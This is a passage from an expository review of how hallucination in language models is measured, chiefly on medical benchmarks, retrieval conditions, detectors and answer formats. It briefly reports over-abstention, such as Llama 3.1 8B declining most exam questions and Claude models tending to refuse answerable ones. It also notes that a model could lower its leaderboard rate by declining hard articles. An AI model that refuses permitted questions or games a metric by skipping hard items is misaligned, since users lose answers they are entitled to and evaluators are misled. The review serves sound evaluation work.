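In the exam and abstract sets, someone has already selected the relevant facts. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, instead has models reply to health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations. These fall under seven themes, including emergencies and situations where the model should ask for more information.

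HealthBench grades each reply against a rubric instead of a single reference answer. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing things that a good reply should include or avoid. For a hypothetical user who writes that a parent has collapsed and is breathing but will not wake up, the rubric could award points for telling the user to call an ambulance at once and deduct points for suggesting a glass of water. A reply can lose points without saying anything false, so subtracting a HealthBench score from 100% does not give a hallucination rate. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, notes that most of the conversations are synthetic. They resemble real consultations more than an exam does, but they are not records of patients seeking care.

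| Set | Source of questions | Size | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | Biomedical experts | 2,747 training and 500 test questions in 2019 | An expert's yes/no, fact, list or summary |
| PubMedQA | Titles of research papers | 1,000 expert-labeled questions | What the paper's abstract concluded |
| MedQA | Medical board exams | 12,723 questions in English | The exam's preferred option |
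| MedMCQA | Indian entrance exams | More than 194,000 questions | The exam's preferred option |
| Med-HALT | Altered exam questions and PubMed records | 18,866 items per reasoning test, 4,916 per memory test | Rejecting a bad option or question, or recalling an article's details |
| MedHallu | PubMedQA, with machine-written false answers | 10,000 questions | Telling the true answer from the false one |
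| HealthBench | Mostly synthetic health conversations | 5,000 conversations | Meeting a physician's rubric |

### What medicine adds to the problem

Biomedical names are often nearly identical, so a grading rule that is merely generous on trivia questions can hide a serious error. For example, sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, and a model that answers KRAS G12D is wrong by one character. Under the word-overlap F1 that SQuAD uses, that answer still scores 0.5 because it shares one of its two words with the reference answer.

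Reference answers can also become outdated as medical evidence changes. The "yes" to the statin question, for example, rests on a comparison of 203 patients who had surgery at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. If larger trials later found no benefit, an up-to-date model working from memory should answer "no", and PubMedQA would mark it wrong. A model given the abstract should still answer "yes", because the question is then about what that study found. Evaluators who use PubMedQA closed-book should first check the reference answers against current evidence, or at least record their dates.

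In PubMedQA, the correct answer to some questions is "maybe", meaning that the study did not settle the question. This differs from abstaining, because "I don't know" describes only the model's own knowledge. A model that answers "yes" to a "maybe" question has overstated the evidence, which is plausibly a kind of medical hallucination, but such errors have little effect on overall accuracy. Only 11% of the labels are "maybe", so a model that never gives that answer can still score 89%. Jin and colleagues also report macro-F1, which computes a score for each of the three answers and averages them with equal weight, so ignoring "maybe" lowers the result much more.

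Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. In the pregnancy question, ceftriaxone and doxycycline both score zero, but physicians prescribe ceftriaxone to pregnant patients and generally avoid doxycycline in the second half of pregnancy because it can affect the baby's teeth and bones. Two models with the same hallucination rate could therefore pose quite different risks. One remedy is to have physicians rate each error's severity and to report the dangerous ones separately.

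### Eleven models on seven tasks

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often models hallucinate about medicine and how much those hallucinations matter. (This is a different group from Kim, Gal and colleagues, who audited definitions of hallucination.) They tested 11 models, seven general and four specialized in medicine, on the seven Med-HALT tasks. They first asked each question plainly, then tried several ways of reducing errors, such as telling the model not to invent information, asking it to reason step by step and supplying search results.

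The median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. This shows that a medical model does not necessarily make fewer errors than a general one, but it cannot show that medical training makes models worse, because the two groups also differ in size, age and general ability. The medical group included PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, small models built on early versions of Meta's Llama, while the general group included leading commercial systems from OpenAI and Google. A fair test would compare each medical model with the general model from which its developers built it.

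Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the researchers' comparisons. The share of hallucination-free responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, so the added line removed about three quarters of its measured errors. Because one line can change the result this much, a published medical hallucination rate needs to come with the exact prompt.

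Physicians also audited the errors and traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to missing knowledge. An earlier version of the paper describes how seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise reviewed five models' responses to 20 case reports from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put each patient's history in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest a diagnosis. The annotators marked each hallucination and rated its risk from 0 (none) to 5 (catastrophic).

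On diagnosis, which sounds like the hardest of the three tasks, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced no hallucinations. GPT-4o did worst at ordering events, with a hallucination rate of 24.6%, and the physicians rated a substantial share of its errors on that task and on laboratory results as significant or considerable risks. The diagnosis results may overstate the models' reliability, because the journal published these cases between 2000 and 2018 and the diagnoses could have been in the training data. Twenty cases are also too few for small differences between models to mean much.

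The annotators also found omissions, which a hallucination rate misses because an omission is not a false statement. In one case a model left out a sharply raised lactate level, a sign that the patient's tissues were short of oxygen. In another it left a patient's use of oxycodone and cocaine out of the history of an opioid use disorder. A physician who relied on either summary could have made a serious mistake.

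The seven Med-HALT tasks can't detect such omissions, because none of them asks a model to summarize a patient's record. Four of the seven test whether a model can recall the titles and web addresses of articles, which no physician is expected to do from memory. A model that invents a PubMed link has hallucinated, but its performance on these tasks is weak evidence of whether it would give a patient sound advice. The other three use exam questions, in which the patient's details are complete and do not change. Lu, Liu and colleagues, who built the *MHB* benchmark around complex clinical tasks, criticize tests of this type for leaving out multi-turn conversations, ambiguous information and circumstances that change as a case develops.

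### Exam scores and clinical use

By 2025, strong models were scoring near the maximum on some medical exams. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) tested 18 models on multiple-choice questions in Swedish. OpenAI's o3 scored 97.0% on general-practice cases, 94.8% on emergency cases and 87.7% on questions from the clinical exam for Swedish doctors, which has a pass mark of 60%. Newer models are stronger still, so such questions now do little to distinguish the best models from one another. The researchers used language models to help write the general-practice and emergency cases, which may also have made those cases easier for language models to answer.

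The same model, o3, scored only 40.6% on a Swedish translation of PubMedQA. The test's design explains this low score better than a gap between passing exams and judging research evidence does. The translated questions average eight words, so the models evidently did not get the abstracts and had to guess what a particular study had found. If the translation kept the original labels, answering "yes" every time would have scored 55.2%, well above o3 and only slightly below the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, at 56.8%. Moëll and colleagues observe that newer models are less inclined to answer "yes" and lose points as a result, and they consider this test the least reliable part of their benchmark.

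Open-ended conversations give better evidence of a gap. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models' average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year. But worst-case scores, which count only the poorest of several replies to the same conversation, were about a third lower than the averages. Models also remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. The worst-case scores matter because a patient gets one reply, not the average of many.

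Two further studies tested models with misleading prompts. In February 2025, researchers asked five popular chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, using questions designed to steer them toward misinformation. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that about half the answers were poor, but because of the study's design, this is not an estimate for everyday use. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, planted false medical details in simulated cases. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that models repeated or elaborated on the false details in up to 83% of cases, and that a cautionary instruction lowered the rate without eliminating the problem. Patients can hold mistaken beliefs too, and standard exam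 questions do not test how a model handles them, because the facts in an exam question are true.

These comparisons are indirect because the studies used different models and questions, and may have judged answers by different standards. They support the conclusion that a high exam score leaves important kinds of failure untested, but they don't support a specific estimate of the gap.

Multiple-choice exams are still useful. Moëll and colleagues point out that a computer can mark them without human help, which makes them practical early on, for example to check a model repeatedly during training. A physician has to read an open answer, or at least write the rubric for it. Exams also give a clear reason to reject some models. If a model chooses doxycycline for the pregnant patient when nitrofurantoin is on the list, it is unlikely to do better when it has to name a drug without a list.

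A correct exam answer does not show that a model would handle the same case in practice. A model that chooses nitrofurantoin has been told that the patient is pregnant and given four drugs to choose from. In a real conversation, the patient might mention only the burning, and the model would have to ask about pregnancy before recommending anything. Published exam questions may also be in a model's training data. Moëll and colleagues themselves warn that near-perfect scores do not mean a model is ready for the clinic.

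Low scores need checking as well. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.4% on the Swedish doctors' exam, mainly because it declined to answer 74% of the questions and told the user to see a medical professional. An evaluator who subtracted that score from 100% would report a hallucination rate of about 94%, although most of the responses contained no medical claim.

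## Giving or withholding the source passage

An evaluator can give the model a question with no passage, a passage that contains the answer, a related passage that lacks it, or one that contains a wrong answer. The correct response differs between these conditions, and a true answer can count as a hallucination in some of them.

### One question under four conditions

One NQ-Open question is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?", with the reference answer "Zone Improvement Plan". The passages below are invented, and the last is deliberately false. The table assumes that the evaluator tells the model to rely only on the passage when there is one.

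| Condition | Passage | Correct response | Hallucination | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | None | "Zone Improvement Plan", or an abstention if the model doesn't know | Any false expansion | Memory |
| Passage with the answer | "ZIP stands for Zone Improvement Plan." | "Zone Improvement Plan" | Any other expansion, or added details | Reading |
| Related passage | "ZIP codes arrived in 1963 and gained four more digits in 1983." | An abstention | Any expansion, even the true one | Restraint |
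| Contradicting passage | "ZIP stands for Zone Inspection Program." | "Zone Inspection Program", preferably attributed to the passage | "Zone Improvement Plan" | Reading when memory disagrees |

The best response in the last two rows depends heavily on the instruction. If the model may also use its own knowledge, the best response in both is "Zone Improvement Plan". This rule about which sources the model may use is the conflict policy *P* in Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination. The evaluator has to state it in the prompt, because otherwise a model that answers "Zone Improvement Plan" hasn't violated its instructions.

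The last column is also only approximate. With no passage, the result depends on whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know, as well as on what it has memorized. When the passage contains the answer, a model that has memorized "Zone Improvement Plan" can get full marks without using the passage. The contradicting passage separates memory from reading, since only a model that uses the passage will reply "Zone Inspection Program".

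*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated settings in which researchers can change what a model sees, or which source should take precedence, while keeping everything else fixed. In some levels of a grid-based game, a notice board contradicts what the model has already observed, and the policy gives precedence to observation. The models consistently followed the notice. A model with that tendency would do well on the contradicting passage above, where the text takes precedence, and badly wherever the policy favors other evidence.

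### What the passage does to detection scores

Researchers often withhold the source passage when they test hallucination detectors. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters by testing detectors on 500 SQuAD 2.0 questions with and without the passage. It also tests them on 500 TriviaQA questions, but only without documents. Two open models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, generated the answers.

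Tong and colleagues' detector extends semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning. The model paraphrases the question three times and answers each version eight times. A program groups the answers by meaning, and a wide spread suggests a hallucination. To decide whether the model had hallucinated, Tong and colleagues generated one more answer with little randomness and compared it with the reference answer. The table gives AUROC for this detector, for ordinary semantic entropy and for EV, a detector based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning).

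| Detector | Model | SQuAD, with passage | SQuAD, no passage | TriviaQA, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues' | Llama3-8B | 0.711 | 0.806 | 0.871 |
| Tong and colleagues' | Qwen3-14B | 0.705 | 0.754 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | Llama3-8B | 0.614 | 0.766 | 0.828 |
| Semantic entropy | Qwen3-14B | 0.533 | 0.669 | 0.817 |
| EV | Llama3-8B | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.838 |
| EV | Qwen3-14B | 0.702 | 0.634 | 0.807 |

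With the passage, semantic entropy did barely better than chance on Qwen3-14B. Tong and colleagues attribute the low scores to hallucinations being rare when the model can read the answer. They don't report how rare, but their F1 scores set an upper limit on the share of wrong answers. As on MedHallu, a detector that flags every answer still has an F1 above zero. If a share *p* of the answers is wrong, its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). Each reported F1 is a detector's best across all possible cut-offs, including one that flags every answer, so none should fall below that value.

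When Llama3-8B was given the passage, the lowest F1 of any detector was 0.276, which means that at most 16% of the model's answers were wrong, or about 80 of 500. The upper limit for Qwen3-14B is about 7%, or 37 answers. Without the passage, the limits rise to 79% for Llama3-8B and 71% for Qwen3-14B. The true rates are probably close to these limits, because the lowest scores mostly come from a detector that ranked answers worse than chance and could do little better than flag every answer.

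Rare errors directly lower a detector's F1. On Llama3-8B, Tong and colleagues' detector had an F1 of 0.411 with the passage and 0.900 without it. Flagging everything would score up to 0.276 with the passage and up to 0.885 without it, so the detector improved on that baseline much more with the passage, even though its F1 was lower.

AUROC doesn't depend on rarity in this way, because it compares pairs of wrong and correct answers, however many there are of each. Having few errors mainly makes the estimate noisy. With 37 errors among 500 answers, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the gap between Qwen3-14B's two SQuAD scores for the new detector. The TriviaQA results also suggest that rarity isn't the full explanation. By the same F1 calculation, at most 30% and 39% of the two models' TriviaQA answers were wrong. That is far fewer than on SQuAD without the passage,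 yet AUROC was higher on TriviaQA.

A likelier explanation is that the passage removes the errors that are easiest to detect. Without it, a model often has to guess, and its guesses vary. Most of the errors that remain when the passage is given are misreadings, which a model can repeat in every attempt. If it always takes "Bald Eagle Protection Act" for the name of the 1937 whaling treaty, its answers agree as closely as correct ones would. Tong and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't apply equally to every detector, because EV did slightly better with the passage than without it.

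At these error rates, withholding the passage lets researchers collect wrong answers from fewer questions. Getting 400 wrong answers from Llama3-8B takes about 500 SQuAD questions without the passages and 2,500 with them. For Qwen3-14B, it takes more than 5,000 questions with the passages.

Results obtained this way are weak evidence about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. RAG systems typically make errors because a passage is missing or misleading, or because the model misreads it. A detector with a closed-book AUROC of 0.806 could drop to 0.711 once the model has the right paragraph, and the SQuAD experiment doesn't show what would happen with the wrong one. Developers need to test the detector on the system's own retrieved passages, with enough questions to produce a useful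 number of errors.

### Passages that fall short

A supplied passage may not contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a passage sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question "Which country does Ali live in?" because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

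The definition of sufficiency doesn't require a reference answer, and the supported answer doesn't have to be true. The correct passage and the passage about the "Zone Inspection Program" are therefore both sufficient. Only the related passage, with its dates and digits, is insufficient. Checking whether a passage is accurate is a separate step.

Joren and colleagues labeled passages in bulk by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro their definition of sufficient context and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 81% for a simple search for the reference answer in the passage. They then applied the method to existing benchmarks, including Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts. In their Musique sample, 55.4% of the questions lacked sufficient context, even though the benchmark supplies its own passages. A single open-book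 error rate for Musique would therefore combine mistakes in reading the passage with failures to abstain when the passage is insufficient.

Passages made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the passages answer some of the questions. But when the passage was insufficient, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any passage may make a model more confident.

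The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the passage didn't contain enough information. Often the model had learned the answer in training, or the passage gave one of two facts and the model supplied the other. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess. Joren and colleagues consider an answer ideal if the passage and what the model learned in training together support it, so by their standard a system that refused whenever the passage was insufficient would withhold many good answers. An evaluator should count those answers as hallucinations only if the model was told to use the passage alone.

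Their models date from 2024, but later work has found the same weakness. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) explicitly instructed 12 models to abstain from questions when the evidence was insufficient. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of those questions. *HalluWorld* suggests that the setting matters too. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on only 0.1% of the grid-game questions that tested whether it recognized the limits of its evidence, but models struggled to know when to abstain in tasks based on long records of computer commands.

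*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Its benchmark, GRAB-RAG, tests three small models on the same questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA with supportive, degraded, missing or misleading evidence, so only the evidence can explain a change in behavior. When the answer was missing and the prompt told the models to abstain, they answered at most 3% of the questions. When a fluent passage supported a wrong answer, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3%.

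The two studies used different models and prompts, but their insufficient passages may also have differed in how close they came to an answer. A passage on the wrong subject is easy to reject. *CLADE* (2026) found that even a completely accurate passage can lead a model to answer when it should abstain, if the passage points toward the answer without being specific enough. For the question about sotorasib, such a passage might state only that the drug targets a variant of the KRAS protein. A reader could fairly reply "a KRAS variant", but a model that names G12D has gone beyond the evidence. An evaluator who builds the related-passage condition from easy mismatches will therefore probably overestimate how reliably models abstain.

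A passage may also answer only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests whether a model answers that part and abstains on the rest. If a user asks what ZIP stands for and when the codes were introduced, the related passage in the first table supports only the date, 1963. One grade for the whole response can't distinguish a model that gives the date and abstains on the meaning from one that refuses to answer either part.

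The main risk of testing only restraint is that a model can score well by refusing every question. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measures over-abstention, the share of cases in which a model declines to answer although it has enough information. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained in every task where the sources contradicted each other, but *LIT-RAGBench* also reports that Claude models tend strongly to over-abstain. To tell good judgment from general caution, an evaluator needs both passages that provide enough information to answer and passages that don't.

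### A biomedical benchmark with wrong labels

*Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, *Science Advances*, November 2025) presents BioRAB, a benchmark that covers 11 datasets and includes tests of "counterfactual robustness" and "self-awareness". For each new item, the search tool finds the most similar examples in a dataset's training data and shows them to the model with their labels. "Counterfactual" examples have deliberately wrong labels. Because BioRAB retrieves labelled examples rather than documents, it does not directly test what happens when a medical system retrieves a document that is plainly wrong.

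The 11 datasets cover five tasks: extracting facts from sentences, predicting how two biomedical entities are related, classifying text, answering exam questions, and judging whether one statement follows from another. Li and colleagues tested five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with three search tools. They then took the best combination of model and search tool for each of eight datasets and changed what it could retrieve. In one test they removed the labels, in another they made 20%, 80% or all of them wrong, and in a third they used examples from other tasks. In the last test, self-awareness, the model had to judge whether a mislabeled example was misleading.

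The table gives F1 on a 100-point scale for four of the datasets in the wrong-label test.

| Dataset | No retrieval | Correct labels | 20% wrong | 80% wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI (does a statement follow?) | 63.2 | 91.2 | 87.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| SDoH (classifying notes on patients' social circumstances) | 74.7 | 81.4 | 75.5 | 13.3 | 0 |
| ADE (extracting drug effects and doses) | 26.8 | 45.7 | 45.1 | 30.1 | 40.0 |
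| PHarmKG (relations among genes, drugs and diseases) | 97.6 | 98.0 | 97.4 | 97.8 | 97.6 |

Performance on SDoH collapsed when the labels were wrong, which suggests that the model was largely copying them. Wrong labels made almost no difference on PHarmKG. On ADE, retrieving entirely mislabeled examples still beat no retrieval, probably because the examples showed the model the output format, as Li and colleagues suggest. (Their text gives a score of about 10 for ADE with 80% wrong labels, but their table gives 30.1.) Sensitivity to bad evidence varies so much across the datasets that an average would not describe any of them.

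The self-awareness results look worse. Among items where a mislabeled example had led to a wrong output, the models identified the example as misleading in under 12% of cases on six of the eight datasets, and never on PHarmKG or BioNLI. These figures need checking before anyone relies on them, because the instruction printed in the paper tells the model to output "False" for a misleading example, while the scoring rule counts "True" as identifying one. If Li and colleagues ran the test as printed, some replies scored as failures were correct.

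Retrieval hurt four of the five models on MedMCQA, BioRAB's only question-answering set. Phi-4's score fell from 66.2 without retrieval to 35.5 with the most helpful of the three search tools. The model received other exam questions rather than medical documents, so the result doesn't show that such documents make answers worse. A question about jaw muscles is unlikely to help a model answer one about antibiotics. Li and colleagues note that other researchers got better results and suspect that their own collection held too little relevant information. For someone building a system that reads medical articles, BioRAB is a useful warning about copied errors, but it doesn't provide a hallucination rate.

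### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* is among the best-known sources of published hallucination rates, and it uses only one of the four conditions. Vectara gives each model a document and asks for a summary based only on it. A grading model called HHEM then compares the summary with the document and scores it from 0 to 1, with any score below 0.5 counted as a hallucination. HHEM doesn't check whether the document itself is true, so the leaderboard measures only faithfulness to the document.

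Vectara chose this design because only a model's developer knows what it was trained on, and because building a grader that could check any claim without a source would require solving the hallucination problem first. These are good reasons to measure faithfulness, but Vectara's claim that summarization is a good analogue for how truthful models are overall is harder to defend. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) scored models separately on factual accuracy and faithfulness, with higher scores meaning fewer hallucinations. OpenAI's o3 scored 100 for faithfulness but 49 for factual accuracy, while xAI's Grok 4 scored 80 and 71. A buyer choosing between them on faithfulness alone would pick o3, even though it was less accurate when answering from memory.

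A ranking can also change depending on whether true additions count as hallucinations. Bao and colleagues had people annotate summaries from the leaderboard that automatic graders had disagreed about. They separated unwanted hallucinations from benign ones, which are unsupported but acceptable to a reader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh when benign and debatable ones counted as well.

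In late 2025, Vectara replaced the documents it asks models to summarize because the best models' scores had bunched together near the top. The old set had 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and Vectara scored models on the 831 that every model had summarized. The new set has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens each, including legal, medical and financial texts, and about half are complex.

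The published rates rose sharply, but not for every model. In August 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting had a rate of 1.4% on the old documents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 2.9%. On the new ones, Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while GPT-5 was above 10%. Grok 4's rate also rose, from 4.8% to above 10%. The change in the test caused these increases, but a reader who saw only the GPT-5 figures might conclude that the model had become several times less reliable.

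Vectara changed the prompt and the grader along with the documents. The new prompt limits summaries to a fifth of the original's length and gives models a set sentence for declining. The grader went from HHEM-2.1 to HHEM-2.3, according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a profile of the project by the software company DEV.co. The rise therefore can't be attributed to the documents alone. Comparisons within the new set are better evidence of the documents' effect, because the prompt and grader are the same for every article. Models hallucinated more on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally more on longer articles.

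A model's rate also now covers only the articles that it summarized, so it could improve its rate by declining the hardest ones. Vectara publishes each model's answer rate and limited its chart of the best 25 models to those that answered at least 95% of the time. Even so, a model at that threshold could have skipped almost 390 articles that a competitor attempted.

### Choosing a condition

Whether a benchmark provides the source passage should depend on what the model will have when people use it. Withholding the passage suits a chatbot that answers from memory. It is also the cheapest test to run and produces the most errors to study, provided the questions make sense without the passage. Providing a passage that contains the answer suits a tool that summarizes a contract or a patient's record, where the user has already chosen the right document. It also shows the best a retrieval system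 could do if its search never failed.

The other two conditions, an inadequate passage and a contradicting one, matter whenever software chooses the documents. Searches often return related passages that don't contain the answer, and a benchmark without such passages can't show whether the model will say that the answer is missing. When a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, the correct response depends on the situation. Someone asking about a newly revised drug label wants the model to follow the passage, whereas someone whose search has turned up a hoax wants the model to rely on its training. The evaluator has to decide which situation the test represents before writing the reference answers.

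For a retrieval system, the safest plan is to ask the same questions under all four conditions and report each result separately. The no-passage run shows which answers the model already knew, so the evaluator can set those questions aside when measuring reading. To estimate an overall error rate, the evaluator should then weight the three passage conditions by how often the real search produces each kind of passage:

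overall error rate = Σ (share of questions in a condition × error rate in that condition)

Suppose a search finds a passage containing the answer for 70% of questions, a related passage without the answer for 25%, and a false passage for 5%, and the model's error rates in these cases are 2%, 40% and 60%. The overall error rate is 1.4% + 10% + 3% = 14.4%, but an evaluator who supplied only passages containing the answer would report 2%. If a better search tool found the answer for 80% of questions and only a related passage for 15%, the overall rate would fall to 10.6% with the same model.

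## Choosing the answer format

An evaluator decides how a model may reply, as well as what it may read. The model can pick a letter, answer yes or no, type a few words, write a paragraph or hold a conversation. Freer formats expose more kinds of error but are harder to grade. The table shows the question about the protein STARD10 in each format.

| Format | Example | Errors it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
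|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | "What does STARD10 do? (A) Inhibits the mTOR pathway (B) Carries lipids (C) Shuffles genes (D) Builds the cell's scaffolding" | Preferring a listed falsehood to the truth | Lucky guesses, and falsehoods that nobody listed |
| Yes, no or maybe | "Does STARD10 carry lipids?" | Accepting a false statement or rejecting a true one | Lucky guesses, and right answers given for wrong reasons |
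| Short answer | "In a few words, what does STARD10 do?" | An invented or misremembered fact | Errors in detail and explanation |
| Paragraph | "Describe STARD10 and its role in the cell." | False details and invented sources | Omissions, unless the grader has a list of required points |
| Conversation | The paragraph, then "Which lipids, and who showed that?" | Errors that carry over from one reply to the next | Whether a late error comes from the new question or an earlier reply |

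### What guessing adds to a score

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and picks at random on the other 40. It will get about 10 of those right by luck, so it scores 70%. With *n* options, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*

An evaluator can rearrange this to estimate the share of answers the model knew, *k* = (*ns* − 1)/(*n* − 1). For a score of 70% on four options, that is (2.8 − 1)/3 = 60%. The correction fails when the model has partial knowledge. If it can rule out two of the four options on each of the 40 questions it doesn't know, it gets 20 of them right and scores 80%, and the formula gives *k* = 73% even though the model still knows only 60% of the answers.

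Guessing also hides how a model would behave without options. Two models might each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On open questions, the first says "I don't know" to the other 40 and the second invents answers, so their error rates are 0% and 40%. If both have to choose from four options, they guess on those 40 questions and each has an error rate of about 30%. Adding "I don't know" as an option can separate them, but only if the scoring rule gives a model some reason to choose it.

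The formula also assumes that a guessing model favors no position. A model that picks A whenever it is unsure will gain if A is correct more often than the other letters. The usual safeguard is to shuffle the options and repeat the test. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* did this with five exam sets and five models. All five models averaged above 80%, so their high scores did not depend on one fixed order of the options.

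A stricter evaluator could give credit only when the model picks the right option in every arrangement. With two arrangements and independent guesses, the model that knows 60 answers would get 40/16 = 2.5 points by luck instead of 10. But shuffling removes only the luck that comes from position, so a model that always picks the longest option will pick the same one in every arrangement.

### Answering from the options alone

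The wording of the options can give away the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on part of each benchmark to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on the rest.

On MMLU, which has four options per question, the trained model scored 39%, against 25% for chance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, against 10% for chance. A language model wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to tell from the correct answer. Extra options therefore lower the score expected from blind guessing but can introduce new clues to the correct answer.

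Repairing a benchmark is also hard. After other researchers showed that picking the odd option out often gave the correct answer on TruthfulQA, its creators released a version with one right and one wrong option per question. Chandak and colleagues' model scored 83% on that version without seeing the questions, compared with 50% by chance.

These figures show that the options contain clues, but they don't establish that every model uses them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that is also given the question may not need the clues. An evaluator can run the same check on a new test by hiding the questions and comparing the score with chance.

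Another way to separate knowledge from test-taking skill is to ask about an invented subject. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) generated textbooks and multiple-choice questions about the Glianorex, an imaginary organ. No model could have learned about it before the material existed, so a score above chance without the textbooks would have to come from clues in the questions and options. This inference is less secure once the material is public, because developers may have trained on it.

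### Taking away the right option

A model can also do well by recognizing a familiar answer. To test this, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical board exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered the original and modified versions of those 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

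Every model was less accurate on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the paper's text and table differ on how much each lost.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both forms, so the drop points to pattern matching. That is plausible, but a model may also have learned that exam questions usually ask for the best option on the list, and so choose the least bad drug over "none". As in Med-HALT, a model that always chose "none" would score 100%. Adding "none" as a wrong option to other questions would show whether a model chooses it only when it is correct.

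The clinician's check matters as much as the scores. Of the 100 altered questions, 32 were left out of the final set, probably in many cases because another option was defensible, as ceftriaxone would be for the pregnant woman with a urinary infection. Med-HALT makes the same substitution in 18,866 questions. If a similar share were faulty, about 6,000 would penalize defensible answers.

In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) reported that models had trouble recognizing when a medical problem could not be answered from the information given. Their benchmark, MetaMedQA, mixes ordinary medical questions with some whose correct option is missing and some that are unknown or unanswerable. Because of this mix, a model can't score well by always declining or always choosing a diagnosis.

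A rerun in *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on 1,373 MetaMedQA items. "Recall" is the share of items of a given kind that a model correctly identified.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Recall, correct option missing | Recall, unknown or unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.4% | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 67.8% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 did much better than the small older model on all three measures. But it still missed about a third of the items with no correct option and 44% of those with no answer, which its overall accuracy does not reveal.

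### Yes, no and maybe

Yes/no questions are even easier to guess. A model that knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses the rest would score about 80% on yes/no questions, compared with 70% on four-option questions. Favoring one answer can also raise the score, as favoring "yes" does on PubMedQA.

One remedy is to ask each question in a positive and a negative form, such as "Does STARD10 carry lipids?" and "Is STARD10 unable to carry lipids?", and give credit only when both answers are right. A model that always answers "yes" scores zero, and one that guesses at random on each question gets about a quarter of the pairs right. But a correct "no" to "Does STARD10 inhibit the mTOR pathway?" doesn't show how the model would describe the protein's function.

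Scores from different formats are hard to compare even within one subject. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* reports results for three kinds of question about thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking scored similarly on single-choice questions (95.4%) and true/false questions (93.5%), but correcting for random guessing would give about 94% and 87% if the single-choice questions had four options.

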